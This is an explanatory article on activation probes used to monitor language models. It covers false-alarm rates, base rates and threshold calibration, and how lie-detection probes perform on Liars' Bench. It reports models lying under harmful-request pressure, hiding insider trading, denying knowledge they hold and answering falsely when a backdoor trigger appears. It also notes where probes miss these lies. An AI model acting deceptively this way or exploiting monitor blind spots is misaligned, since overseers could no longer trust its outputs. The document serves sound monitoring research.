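# How activation probes generalize, and how often they raise false alarms in deployment

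## What an activation probe is and how its errors are counted

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a language model computes while processing text and turns them into a score for one property. The property may belong to the user's request (is this a plan for a cyber attack?), the model's reply (is this statement deceptive?) or the situation (could bad advice here do serious harm?). Developers like probes mainly because they are cheap. The model computes the numbers anyway, so a probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running it, whereas having a second language model check every conversation can double that cost. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports that Google DeepMind has put probes for cyber misuse into user-facing versions of its Gemini model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes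 a safeguard at Anthropic in which a probe screens every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 for help with weapons of mass destruction.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained simple classifiers on the inner layers of image-recognition networks to test whether information about some factor was present in each part of the network. They compared these probes to thermometers, which take readings in many places without changing what they measure. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, applied the method to honesty, power-seeking and other traits of language models, and proposed it as a way to make models more transparent. They cautioned that a direction in the activations that predicts honesty is evidence only of a correlation. A causal claim needs a further experiment in which the researcher changes the activations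 and observes a change in behaviour.

### From activations to one score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector for each token, called an activation, which is often thousands of numbers long. The activation carries information from the earlier text as well as from the token itself, so the activation on the last word of a reply can contain information about an instruction given many sentences earlier.

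The designer of a probe must choose which layers to use. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared layers by cross-validation and chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. Cunningham and colleagues joined the activations of all layers into one vector and found that using fewer layers let more attacks through.

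The simplest probe is linear. For the activation $x_t$ at token $t$ it computes

$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot x_t + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $w$ is a vector of weights, as long as the activation, and $b$ is a single number, the bias. The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and sums the results. Adding the bias gives a total, which the sigmoid $\sigma$ maps to a number between 0 and 1. With a toy activation of (2, −1, 0.5), weights of (1, 0.5, −2) and a bias of 0.3, the total is 0.8 and the sigmoid turns it into 0.69. This output can be read as a probability only on data where about 69% of the cases with that output have the property. The scores below are the totals before the sigmoid, which are easier to add and compare.

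Training a probe means finding $w$ and $b$ from labelled examples. Logistic regression searches for the weights that best separate the two classes. A simpler method subtracts the average activation of one class from the average of the other and uses the difference as $w$. Either way, the probe takes very little computation to run. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that an all-layer probe on a 27-billion-parameter model uses about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for running a separate 4-billion-parameter model.

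A linear probe gives one score per token, but a decision about a message needs one score per message, so the token scores must be combined, for example by taking their mean or maximum. If nine tokens in a ten-token message score −2 and one scores +6, the mean is −1.2 and the maximum is 6. With an alarm threshold of 0, only the maximum triggers an alarm. Whether that alarm is correct depends on the message. If the high-scoring token is the core of a harmful request inside ordinary text, the mean has diluted it and missed the request. If it is the word "exploited" in a student's question about the 2017 Equifax data breach, the maximum has produced a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues use questions of this kind as hard negatives, which are benign cases that closely resemble harmful ones.

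Taking the maximum score across tokens also makes false alarms more likely on longer inputs. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of scoring above the threshold, a harmless ten-token message would raise a false alarm about 1% of the time, and a thousand-token message about 63% of the time. This is one reason long inputs need their own probe designs.

Averaging over a short sliding window and then taking the highest window average is a compromise between the mean and the maximum. In the example, a window of three tokens reduces the lone spike from 6 to 0.67, while three high tokens in a row would keep the full 6. Cunningham and colleagues average over 16 tokens during training so that one stray activation doesn't get a whole exchange flagged. McKenzie and colleagues compared six ways of combining tokens and got the best results from the plain mean and two weighted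 averages, one that weights tokens by their own scores and one (the "attention" probe) that learns the weights. Using only the last token did poorly. The maximum came close to the best on one medical dataset, where they suspect that a few specific words indicate how high the stakes are. Choosing an aggregation method therefore means guessing whether the property is spread over a text or concentrated in one spot, and a guess based on the training data may be wrong for deployment traffic.

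### Where the labelled examples come from

Real examples of a model deceiving someone are scarce and hard to label, so researchers create their own, usually as contrast pairs, which are two nearly identical texts that differ in the property of interest. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) gives an example. In both texts, the user asks for a fact and the assistant gives the unfinished reply "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, is "You are an honest AI assistant." in one text and "You are a deceptive AI assistant." in the other. The probe learns only from the reply, which is 7 of the text's 56 tokens, because a probe that also learned from the system prompt could simply detect the word "deceptive". Since the 7 tokens are the same in both texts, any difference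 in their activations must come from the system prompt.

*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) describes a set of 306 pairs in a similar format. The dishonest half starts with the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", followed by the response "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris, France." In the honest half, the instruction is to pretend to be an honest person.

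The sentence in the "dishonest" example, "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris," is true, and the researchers supplied it to the model. The label records the instruction that came before the sentence. The researchers hope that when a model is instructed to deceive, its activations contain something like an intention to deceive, even while it processes a true sentence, and that the same pattern appears when a model deceives without being told to. Constructing the pairs does not test this hypothesis.

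Other data comes closer to lying because the model writes the falsehood itself, though a prompt still induces it to. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK government's AI Security Institute put each trivia question to a model twice, once under a prompt that induces honesty and once under a prompt that induces lying. They kept only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, as evidence that it knows the truth. They warn that a role-playing prompt may still lead a model to sincerely adopt the false belief, in which case its answer is wrong but not a lie.

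When a probe is meant to detect a property of a request rather than a reply, researchers commonly have another language model write the examples. McKenzie and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, but the first batches used particular words so often that they had to restructure the process. They then filtered out examples in which confounding words such as "minor" or "trivial" revealed whether the stakes were high or low.

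### Counting errors on ten examples

A probe raises an alarm when its score exceeds a threshold that someone has set. The table below shows invented scores for five real cases and five benign ones, with the threshold at 1.0. The last two columns show the same examples with 1.0 added to every score.

| Example | Truth | Score | Alarm | Score + 1.0 | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | real | 3.1 | yes | 4.1 | yes |
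| B | real | 2.4 | yes | 3.4 | yes |
| C | real | 1.6 | yes | 2.6 | yes |
| D | benign | 1.2 | yes | 2.2 | yes |
| E | real | 0.7 | no | 1.7 | yes |
| F | benign | 0.3 | no | 1.3 | yes |
| G | benign | −0.6 | no | 0.4 | no |
| H | real | −0.9 | no | 0.1 | no |
| I | benign | −1.4 | no | −0.4 | no |
| J | benign | −2.2 | no | −1.2 | no |

With the original scores, three of the five real cases raise an alarm, so the true-positive rate (TPR) is 60%. One of the five benign cases also raises an alarm, so the false-positive rate (FPR) is 20%. Together, these rates are the probe's operating point. Lowering the threshold to 0 raises the TPR to 80% and the FPR to 40%. The share of alarms that are real depends on both rates and on how rare the real cases are.

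AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen real case scores above a randomly chosen benign one. Five real and five benign cases make 25 pairs. Real cases A, B and C each outscore all five benign cases, E outscores four and H outscores two, so the real case scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, giving an AUROC of 0.84. Random scores would average 0.5, and a perfect ordering would give 1.

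Adding 1.0 to every score pushes E and F over the threshold. F becomes a second false alarm, alongside D, which doubles the FPR to 40%, while detecting E raises the TPR to 80%. AUROC stays at 0.84 because the order of the scores hasn't changed, so someone tracking only AUROC would miss both changes.

A linear probe can easily produce such a shift. If a new system prompt or an unfamiliar format moves every activation by the same vector $d$, the new score is $w \cdot (x + d) + b$, which is the old score plus $w \cdot d$, the same constant for every example. Real shifts seldom change every score equally. If only the benign scores rose by 1.0, the FPR would again be 40%, the TPR would stay at 60%, and AUROC would fall to 0.72.

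*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports an experiment in which the experimenters fitted a direction and a threshold on each of 20 subject domains and tested them on every other domain. AUROC across domains nearly matched AUROC within them. The thresholds that allowed 5% false positives on their own domain allowed a median of 7% on other domains, and between 26% and 31% at the 95th percentile of domain pairs.

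Bajwa and Poesio nevertheless prefer AUROC as their main measure, saying that ranking is what matters in monitoring. That is fair if reviewers collect a day's conversations and read them in order from the highest score. But a system that must decide on each message as it arrives has to use a threshold set from earlier data. They also argue, more convincingly, that accuracy at a fixed threshold would be a poor way to compare probes whose scores are on different scales.

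A probe with a high AUROC can also miss many positives at a low FPR. McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on their development datasets, but on the test datasets their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at an FPR of 1%. The measured TPR also depends on how the threshold is set. Cooney and colleagues replicated a deception probe from Apollo Research that had a published TPR of at least 96% at an FPR of 1%. They found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and after they corrected it, the TPR was 73.2%.

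### What follows an alarm

How many errors are tolerable depends on what the system does when the probe flags something. An automatic block stops the reply as soon as the score crosses the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues note that when a classifier checks a reply during generation, a single flag blocks everything after it, so a false positive denies an innocent user the rest of the answer. Kramár and colleagues account for this harm by choosing the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of errors, with weights of 50 for the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic, 5 for the miss rate on attacks, and 2 for the false-positive rate on hard negatives.

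False positives do less harm when the probe only flags cases for review by a person or a slower, better classifier, because each one wastes only some money or a few minutes. McKenzie and colleagues conclude from their 43% that the probe should not be the sole basis for acting on users, but could serve as a first filter at FPRs of 20 to 40%, where it catches far more. In Anthropic's system, a high probe score likewise triggers a second classifier, and a weighted combination of the two scores determines the final decision.

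A probe used as a transparency signal shows its reading directly to a user, developer or auditor, who takes it as information about the model's internal state. It need not raise an alarm. Zou and colleagues drew token-by-token maps of "dishonest" activity as a model answered questions. Bajwa and Poesio describe an earlier "Transparency Dashboard", which used linear probes to show people what a chatbot had inferred about their age, gender, education and social position, and which helped participants notice biased behaviour. An error in such a display leaves a person with a false belief about the model, often with no second check to correct it, but does not block anyone.

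Cooney and colleagues describe two goals for lie detectors. The first is to serve as one auditing tool among several, where a moderate signal is useful even if the detector picks up general misbehaviour rather than lying. The second is to support confident claims about what a model believes, which requires far more reliability. They judge this second goal well out of reach for current methods.

All three uses rely on figures computed on particular examples, mostly synthetic or curated ones. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) shows that such figures may not hold on real traffic. It tested detectors for jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's safeguards) on Meta's Llama-2, with thresholds set for 5% false positives on Dolly, a curated prompt collection. The false-positive rate stayed close to 5% on held-out prompts from the same collection but exceeded 5% on prompts from real users. This happened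 because the curated prompts scored lower, which lowered the threshold. For one of the detectors, calibrating on the same number of real-user prompts gave a lower false-positive rate, so the problem was the kind of prompt and not the sample size.

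## What base rates, thresholds and sample sizes imply

When real cases are rare, even a probe with low error rates can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges a day and 100 of them are real cases. A probe with a TPR of 95% catches 95 of the 100. If its FPR is 1%, it also raises about 10,000 false alarms on the other 999,900 exchanges. Its precision, the share of alarms that are real, is then 95 out of roughly 10,100, or 0.9%.

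### Precision and the base rate

Bayes' rule gives the general formula. Let $\pi$ be the base rate, here 1 in 10,000. Real cases that raise an alarm make up a share $\pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR}$ of all traffic, and benign cases that raise one make up a share $(1-\pi)\cdot \mathrm{FPR}$. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \mathrm{FPR}}$$

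The same rule is easier to use in the form of odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{\mathrm{TPR}}{\mathrm{FPR}}$$

Before any alarm, the odds that an exchange is a real case are 1 to 9,999. An alarm from this probe multiplies those odds by 95% / 1% = 95, which raises them to only about 1 to 105. Catching every real case would barely help, since an alarm would then multiply the odds by 100 instead of 95. Cutting the FPR to 0.05% helps far more, reducing false alarms to about 500 and raising precision to 16%. The FPR must fall to about 0.0095%, or one false alarm in every 10,500 benign exchanges, before an alarm is as likely to be right as wrong.

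The base rate of 1 in 10,000 is a guess in most applications. This table shows the precision for other values, with the TPR held at 95%.

| Base rate | FPR 1% | FPR 0.05% | FPR 0.0095% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 66% | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 16% | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 9.1% |

Holding the TPR at 95% is optimistic, because raising the threshold to cut the FPR also lowers the TPR. On a test set with equal numbers of real and benign cases, the probe with the 1% FPR would have a precision of 99%, so precision measured on balanced data is almost useless for predicting precision in deployment.

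The same problem arose decades earlier with lie detectors for people. The US Department of Energy used polygraph tests to screen employees, and the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) calculated the expected results for a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees that includes 10 spies. The calculation assumes an accuracy index (the same quantity as AUROC) of 0.90, which is higher than the council expected of real polygraphs. With a threshold low enough to catch 8 of the 10 spies, 1,598 innocent employees also fail the test. A much higher threshold reduces the number of innocent employees who fail to 39, but then 8 of the 10 spies pass.

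People who fail a polygraph are much more likely to be deceptive when deception is common, as it is among criminal suspects. The National Research Council considered a weaker test, with an accuracy index of 0.80, that catches half of the deceptive people. If half the suspects are guilty, 81% of those who fail are deceptive, compared with 0.4% when one person in 1,000 is deceptive. These numbers come from a simple model of how the scores are distributed, and the council warned readers to trust only their order of magnitude.

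The council also concluded that the base rate matters more than the test's accuracy or threshold. That holds over the range of thresholds it plotted, but the odds formula shows that when cases are rare, cutting the FPR tenfold raises precision about as much as a tenfold rise in the base rate. A probe that seldom gives benign inputs top scores could therefore avoid the polygraph's low precision, provided that someone can show that its FPR is low enough.

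Another way to raise precision is to run a second test on the cases the probe flags. The National Research Council noted that medicine sometimes screens for very rare conditions with imperfect tests, but only where the test is far more accurate than the polygraph or a better follow-up test exists. The polygraph had no such follow-up, but a probe's alarms can often be checked by a slower classifier or a human reviewer. If a second classifier confirms 95% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones, about 90 real and 500 false alarms remain, and the precision rises from 0.9% to 15%. This assumes that the 5% rate holds on the probe's own false alarms. These tend to resemble real cases, so a rate measured on ordinary traffic would probably be too low.

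### False alarms per message and per task

An FPR also needs a unit. The probe may score every message, while the harm of a false alarm falls on a whole conversation, a task or a user. If each of $n$ harmless messages independently has a chance $p$ of raising an alarm, then the chance that none does is $(1-p)^n$, and the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The arithmetic for the maximum over tokens also applies to AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps or attempts (Gao, 2026, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*). With a false-positive rate of 5% per step, the rate per task is 22.6% for 5 steps, 40.1% for 10 and 64.2% for 20. At a much lower rate of 0.05% per message, a user who sends 100 innocent messages still has about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm.

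Steps in the same task are rarely independent, because they share a user, a subject and most of their text. Without any assumption about dependence, the rate per task can be anywhere from $p$ to $np$ (or 1, if $np$ is larger). With ten steps per task and a false-alarm rate of 5% per step, the rate per task is 5% if the same 5% of tasks raise an alarm at every step, and 50% if no task raises more than one. Suppose instead that in a tenth of harmless tasks, perhaps those about computer security, each step has an independent 50% chance of a false alarm, and the other tasks never raise one. The average per step is still 5%, but the rate per task is about 10%, a quarter of what the independence formula gives.

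Gao concludes that no amount of extra data on single steps can determine the false-alarm rate per task. The direct solution is to take the highest score in each harmless task and set the threshold from those maxima. A cruder solution is to divide the allowed rate per task by the number of steps. For a ten-step task, a limit of 0.5% per step guarantees at most 5% per task, however the steps depend on each other. If the steps are independent, this limit is only slightly stricter than necessary, since 0.51% would be enough.

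Precision also depends on whether flags are counted per exchange or per task. Suppose the million daily exchanges belong to 100,000 tasks of ten exchanges each, and the FPR is 0.05% per exchange. If errors are independent, the probe flags about 500 harmless tasks a day. If the 100 harmful exchanges are spread over 100 tasks, the probe catches 95 of those tasks, and the precision per task is 16%, as before. But if 10 attackers each send ten of the harmful exchanges in a single task, the probe flags 10 harmful tasks and the same 500 harmless ones. The precision per task is then 2%, and a reviewer would open 50 harmless tasks for every harmful one.

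### How many benign cases a threshold needs

In practice, developers estimate the FPR from a calibration set, a sample of benign cases kept out of training and used to choose the threshold. For a target FPR of 5%, the obvious method is to pick the threshold that 5% of these cases exceed. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested this method on 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 cases each, about half of them benign. The chosen threshold had a true FPR below 5% in only about half of the datasets, and cross-validation did no better. The threshold depends on the few highest benign scores in the sample, which by chance are too low about as often as too high.

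To be confident about the true FPR, one can ask how the strictest threshold that the data can supply might fail. That threshold is the highest score among the $m$ benign calibration cases. Let $\alpha$ be the FPR that the developer will accept, and imagine the score that exactly a share $\alpha$ of all benign traffic exceeds. The chosen threshold is too low only if all $m$ calibration cases fall below that score. Each does so with probability $1-\alpha$, so for independent cases the chance of failure is $(1-\alpha)^m$. The developer wants this to be at most some small number $\delta$, such as 5%. Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality when dividing by the negative number $\log(1-\alpha)$, gives

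$$(1-\alpha)^m \le \delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

Showing with 95% confidence ($\delta = 5\%$) that the FPR is at most 10% requires at least 29 benign cases. A limit of 5% requires 59, and a limit of 1% requires 299. For a small limit $\alpha$, the minimum is close to $3/\alpha$. The 0.05% rate in the running example requires 5,990 cases, a rate of 0.01% about 30,000, and the rate that gives even odds about 31,500. A test on a few hundred benign prompts therefore cannot support a claim about the error rates that matter for rare targets, however well the probe scores.

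These minimums apply only to the benign cases held out for setting the threshold. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes that controlling the FPR this way requires no minimum amount of training data. Meeting the minimums doesn't guarantee a high TPR. With exactly 59 cases, the threshold is the highest benign score, so one unusual benign prompt could set it so high that the probe misses nearly everything it should catch.

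A larger calibration set lets the developer discard some of the extreme scores. Suppose the threshold is the $r$-th highest benign score, and only scores strictly above it raise an alarm. This threshold is too low only if at most $r-1$ calibration cases fall in the top share $\alpha$ of the benign distribution. The number of cases that fall there follows a binomial distribution, so the chance of failure is at most

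$$\sum_{i=0}^{r-1}\binom{m}{i}\alpha^i(1-\alpha)^{m-i}$$

This is the order-statistic bound. An order statistic is the value at a given rank in a sorted sample. Tong and colleagues choose the lowest threshold for which this sum is at most $\delta$. Setting $r=1$ recovers the minimum sample size.

With 100 benign cases and a limit of 5%, the sum is 3.7% for the second-highest score and 11.8% for the third-highest. The developer must therefore take the second-highest, which only one calibration case exceeds. The measured FPR on the calibration set is then 1%, which leaves a margin below the 5% limit to allow for sampling error. More data makes this margin smaller. In one of Gao's experiments, with 372 benign cases, the rule selected the twelfth-highest score, for a measured rate of 3%. Another had only 23 independent benign cases, fewer than the 29 needed for even a 10% limit. In that situation,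 Gao's procedure sets the threshold at infinity, so the probe never raises an alarm.

The order-statistic bound makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution, and tied scores make it more conservative. Simpler bounds can be much weaker at low rates. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) studies detectors that learn only from safe activations and flag whatever looks unusual. It proves that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true FPR exceeds the FPR measured on $m$ safe cases by at most $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2m)}$. This holds for every possible threshold at once, so a developer can look at the scores before choosing one. At 95% confidence, however, the margin is 13.6 percentage points with 100 cases, and shrinking it to 0.01 points would take more than 180 million. With the order-statistic bound, a developer can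 certify a 0.01% rate at the same confidence with 30,000 cases.

The order-statistic bound assumes that the calibration cases are independent draws from the same distribution as the benign cases in deployment. It is easy to overestimate how many cases are independent. A thousand prompts that a language model wrote from 20 templates may carry little more information about the highest scores than 20 prompts would, and several steps from one task are not independent cases. Matching the deployed distribution is even harder, because users, subjects and system prompts change after the sample is taken.

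The guarantee also applies only to the average over all benign traffic, so an overall FPR of 5% could mean a rate of 50% for a tenth of users and zero for everyone else. Gao adds that the guarantee does not hold if someone keeps readjusting the threshold after looking at the results.

Using real traffic solves the problem of matching the distribution, but nobody knows for certain which exchanges are benign. A random sample of 30,000 exchanges from the running example would contain about 3 real cases. If the developer treats them all as benign and uses the highest score as the threshold, that score will probably come from one of the real cases, and the probe will then catch almost nothing. A check of the FPR alone would not reveal the fault, because the FPR stays below its limit. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) shows that mislabelled data can make the standard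 rule too cautious in this way, and proposes a correction that uses a lower-ranked score as the threshold. At a limit of 0.01%, it may be simpler to have people read the few dozen highest-scoring exchanges and remove the real cases.

### Guarantees that hold on average

Conformal risk control, a method for choosing thresholds from held-out data, needs fewer cases because it promises less. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply it to monitors that score a model's output step by step and count a false alarm whenever any step of a safe output crosses the threshold. If $a$ of the $m$ safe calibration outputs raise an alarm, the rule accepts the threshold when

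$$\frac{a+1}{m+1}\le \alpha$$

When a new safe output's score is ranked with the $m$ calibration scores, it is equally likely to take any of the $m+1$ places, and it would raise an alarm in $a+1$ of them. This argument requires the new output to be exchangeable with the calibration outputs, meaning that their order carries no information, but it doesn't require full independence. With no false alarms in the calibration set, the rule needs 19 cases for a 5% limit and 9,999 for a 0.01% limit, about a third of the numbers above.

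But the true FPR stays within the limit only on average over the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, so the FPR at any one threshold may exceed it. The figures below are for 100 benign cases and a limit of 5%.

| Rule | Calibration cases allowed above the threshold | Chance that the true FPR exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Match the measured rate | 5 | 62% |
| Conformal, on average | 4 | 44% |
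| Order statistic, 95% confidence | 1 | 3.7% |

A company that calibrates hundreds of separate monitors might reasonably accept a guarantee that holds on average. A company that sets a single threshold for all its users calibrates only once, so it should want the stronger guarantee, which holds with high probability for that one calibration. Schirmer and colleagues also recommend the high-probability version when a violation would have serious consequences and there is enough data.

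The experiments used scores from separate verifier models, not probes, but the rules for setting the threshold need only a score. On mathematics problems, both the average and the high-probability versions kept false alarms within their limits, and the average version caught more wrong solutions. A calibration rule can limit false alarms even when the score is useless, but how much a monitor caught depended heavily on the quality of its scores. With a verifier trained to detect harmful text token by token, the monitors caught nearly all harmful outputs in one dataset. With Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, they caught fewer than 80% in a set of adversarial conversations.

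### Fixing the false-positive rate or minimising a cost

All the rules above start from a limit on the FPR and then catch as many real cases as they can. This is the Neyman-Pearson approach, after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. The main alternative is to put a price on each kind of error and choose the threshold with the lowest expected cost. With a cost $c_F$ for a false alarm and $c_M$ for a miss, the cost per exchange is

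$$c_F\,(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR} + c_M\,\pi\,(1-\mathrm{TPR})$$

The base rate appears in this formula, so the best threshold depends on it. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) gives an example with two bell-shaped score distributions of equal width, the benign one centred on 0 and the other on 2. A threshold of 1.65 holds the FPR at 5% however common each class is. The threshold that minimises total errors is 1 when the classes are equally common. It falls to 0.65 when the second class is twice as common as the benign one, which raises the FPR to 25.7%.

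Rare targets raise the threshold that minimises total errors. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, that threshold is about 5.6 in the same example, and the detector catches fewer than 2 in 10,000 real cases. Never raising an alarm makes only 100 errors in a million exchanges, and few detectors can beat that. Minimising errors is therefore a poor goal for a safety monitor unless misses are weighted much more heavily than false alarms. If one miss counts as much as 9,999 false alarms, the best threshold returns to 1, and the detector raises about 160,000 false alarms a day. Every threshold that anyone would plausibly use lies between 1 and 5.6.

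The result therefore depends almost entirely on the weight given to each kind of error, and there is no agreed weight for missing a rare but catastrophic misuse. Kramár and colleagues chose weights for Gemini that multiply error rates rather than error counts, so each weight reflects both how bad they consider an error and how common they think that kind of traffic is. Tong and colleagues add that cost-weighted methods give no probabilistic guarantee about either error rate. Gao's experiments did not measure the costs of reviewing or blocking, and Gao sets a limit on false alarms instead.

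A limit on the FPR is easier to justify when it is based on something outside the probe, such as the number of alarms reviewers can read. If they can read 600 a day, the running example allows about 500 false alarms, or an FPR of 0.05%, and certifying a threshold at that rate takes at least 5,990 benign cases. Limits of 1% or 5% taken from the research literature have no such basis. Chen and colleagues also note that controlling the FPR alone does not limit the miss rate. A developer might accept an FPR of 0.06% if it raised the TPR from 40% to 90%. Testing a few thresholds on either side of the limit, with real cases as well as benign ones, would reveal such a trade-off.

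### Estimating prevalence from the flag rate

A developer may also want to run the calculation backwards and learn how common the target is from how often the probe fires. The flag rate $f$, the share of all traffic that raises an alarm, is the sum of the real and the false alarms:

$$f = \pi\cdot\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot\mathrm{FPR}$$

Solving for the base rate gives

$$\pi = \frac{f-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

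In the running example with an FPR of 1%, the probe raises 10,094 alarms in a million exchanges, so $f$ is 1.0094%. Subtracting 1% leaves 0.0094%, and dividing by 94% gives 0.01%, which is the correct 100 cases in a million.

If the true FPR is still 1% but the developer estimates it at 0.95%, the formula gives 632 real cases, more than six times the true number. If the developer estimates it at 1.05%, the formula gives a negative number. Nearly all flags are false alarms, so an error of one twentieth in the FPR changes the result by several times the number of real cases. As a rule, once the uncertainty in the FPR is as large as the base rate, the developer cannot use the corrected estimate to tell a rare problem from no problem.

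Reducing that uncertainty takes very large samples. Measuring an FPR of 1% to within 0.01 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 3.8 million benign cases, and that margin is still as large as the base rate. A margin a tenth as wide takes a hundred times as many cases. A stricter threshold reduces the number needed. At an FPR of 0.05%, about 190,000 cases give the 0.01-point margin. Typical test sets are far smaller. Gao's exact confidence intervals show that zero false alarms among 75 benign cases is compatible with an FPR of 4.8%, or 48,000 false alarms a day in the running example.

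The flag rate also varies by chance from day to day. At an FPR of 1%, the daily number of false alarms typically varies by about 100, which is as many as there are real cases. Averaging over several months removes most of this variation, but it doesn't correct an error in the FPR, which biases every day's estimate in the same direction.

The flag rate $f$ still gives an upper bound on the base rate. True alarms cannot outnumber all alarms, so the base rate is at most $f/\mathrm{TPR}$, or about 1.1% in the example. Calculating this bound doesn't require the FPR, but it does require the probe's TPR on the real cases in the traffic. If the probe catches only 43% of them, the bound rises to 2.3%.

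Reading a random sample of the alarms gives a better estimate of the number of real cases. If reviewers read 1,000 of the 10,094 alarms and find 9 real cases, the precision is 0.9%, with a 95% interval from about 0.4% to 1.7%. Multiplying by the number of alarms and dividing by the TPR gives about 96 real cases a day, with a range from roughly 45 to 180. This calculation doesn't use the FPR, so 1,000 labels can give a better estimate than millions of benign test cases could. But the estimate depends on reviewers being able to recognise a real case, which is fairly easy for a request to build a weapon and much harder when they must judge whether the model believed what it wrote.

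## Probes trained on instructed lies, tested on other kinds of lie

Testing a lie detector requires knowing what the model believes. Liars' Bench, a test collection by Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025), takes a model's belief to be whatever it consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie. A reply that contradicts this belief counts as a lie, which separates lies from honest mistakes. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the collection holds 72,863 lies and honest replies in seven settings. Four open models generated the replies: Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and Gemma-3-27B.

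Researchers can train a probe on a model that was told to be honest or dishonest, freeze the probe, and score it on lies that arose in other ways. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) began this line of work. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the 2025 probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 on tests such as concealed insider trading, but sometimes fired on completely honest replies.

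### Which lies the Liars' Bench probes miss

In three of the seven settings, the prompt orders or encourages the lie. In "instructed deception", the system prompt tells the model to answer a true-or-false question wrongly. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) gives an example in which Llama claims that Bishkek is a traditional Kyrgyz dish. In the "convincing game", the user asks whether the model would call itself, say, selfish or supportive, and the system prompt tells it to lie or to convince the user of one answer. In "insider trading", the model conceals misconduct.

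In the two "harm-pressure" settings, the model lies without being asked to. A user states a harmful purpose, such as building a bioweapon, and presents a hazardous multiple-choice question. In "harm-pressure choice", the model picks a different answer than it does in a neutral context. In "harm-pressure knowledge report", the user asks only whether the model knows the answer, and the model denies knowledge that it has shown elsewhere.

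The last two settings use models that Kretschmar and colleagues fine-tuned to lie. The "gender secret" model has information about the user's gender but denies having it. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes the "soft trigger" models as correctly answering true-or-false questions about a passage unless the prompt opens with a trigger, such as a formal greeting.

The benchmark's main probe, the Mean Probe, is trained on pairs like the Eiffel Tower example, in which the same statement follows an honest instruction in one case and a dishonest one in the other. The Follow-Up Probe reads the model's activation at the answer "No", which is supplied after the question "Was your last response deceptive?" The Upper-Bound Probe is trained on the benchmark's own lies to estimate the best performance a probe could reach. Kretschmar and colleagues also had a language model judge the transcripts. Al Zami and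 colleagues report that this judge did best overall but could not detect the lies in the knowledge-report setting, where the truth depends on what the model knows. Only the Upper-Bound Probe detected those lies.

The table gives AUROCs on Llama for two versions of the instruction-pair probe. One is the published Mean Probe, at layer 20. Al Zami and colleagues trained the other by the same recipe at layer 40, the middle of the network.

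| Setting | Source of the lie | Layer 20 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | prompt | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Instructed deception | prompt | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Insider trading | prompt | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Gender secret | fine-tuning | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Harm-pressure choice | harmful request | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | harmful request | 0.12 | 0.94 |

At layer 20, the probe ranks lies well wherever the prompt encourages lying and does worse than chance everywhere else. An AUROC of 0.12 means that an honest reply outscores a lie 88% of the time. Using layer 40 instead corrects the ranking in the knowledge-report setting but reverses it on insider trading. A developer who validated only on instructed deception would see AUROCs of 0.95 at one layer and 0.97 at the other, and would miss both failures.

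The Mean Probe does no better on the other three models, averaging 0.53 on Qwen, 0.57 on Mistral and 0.53 on Gemma across the settings available for each.

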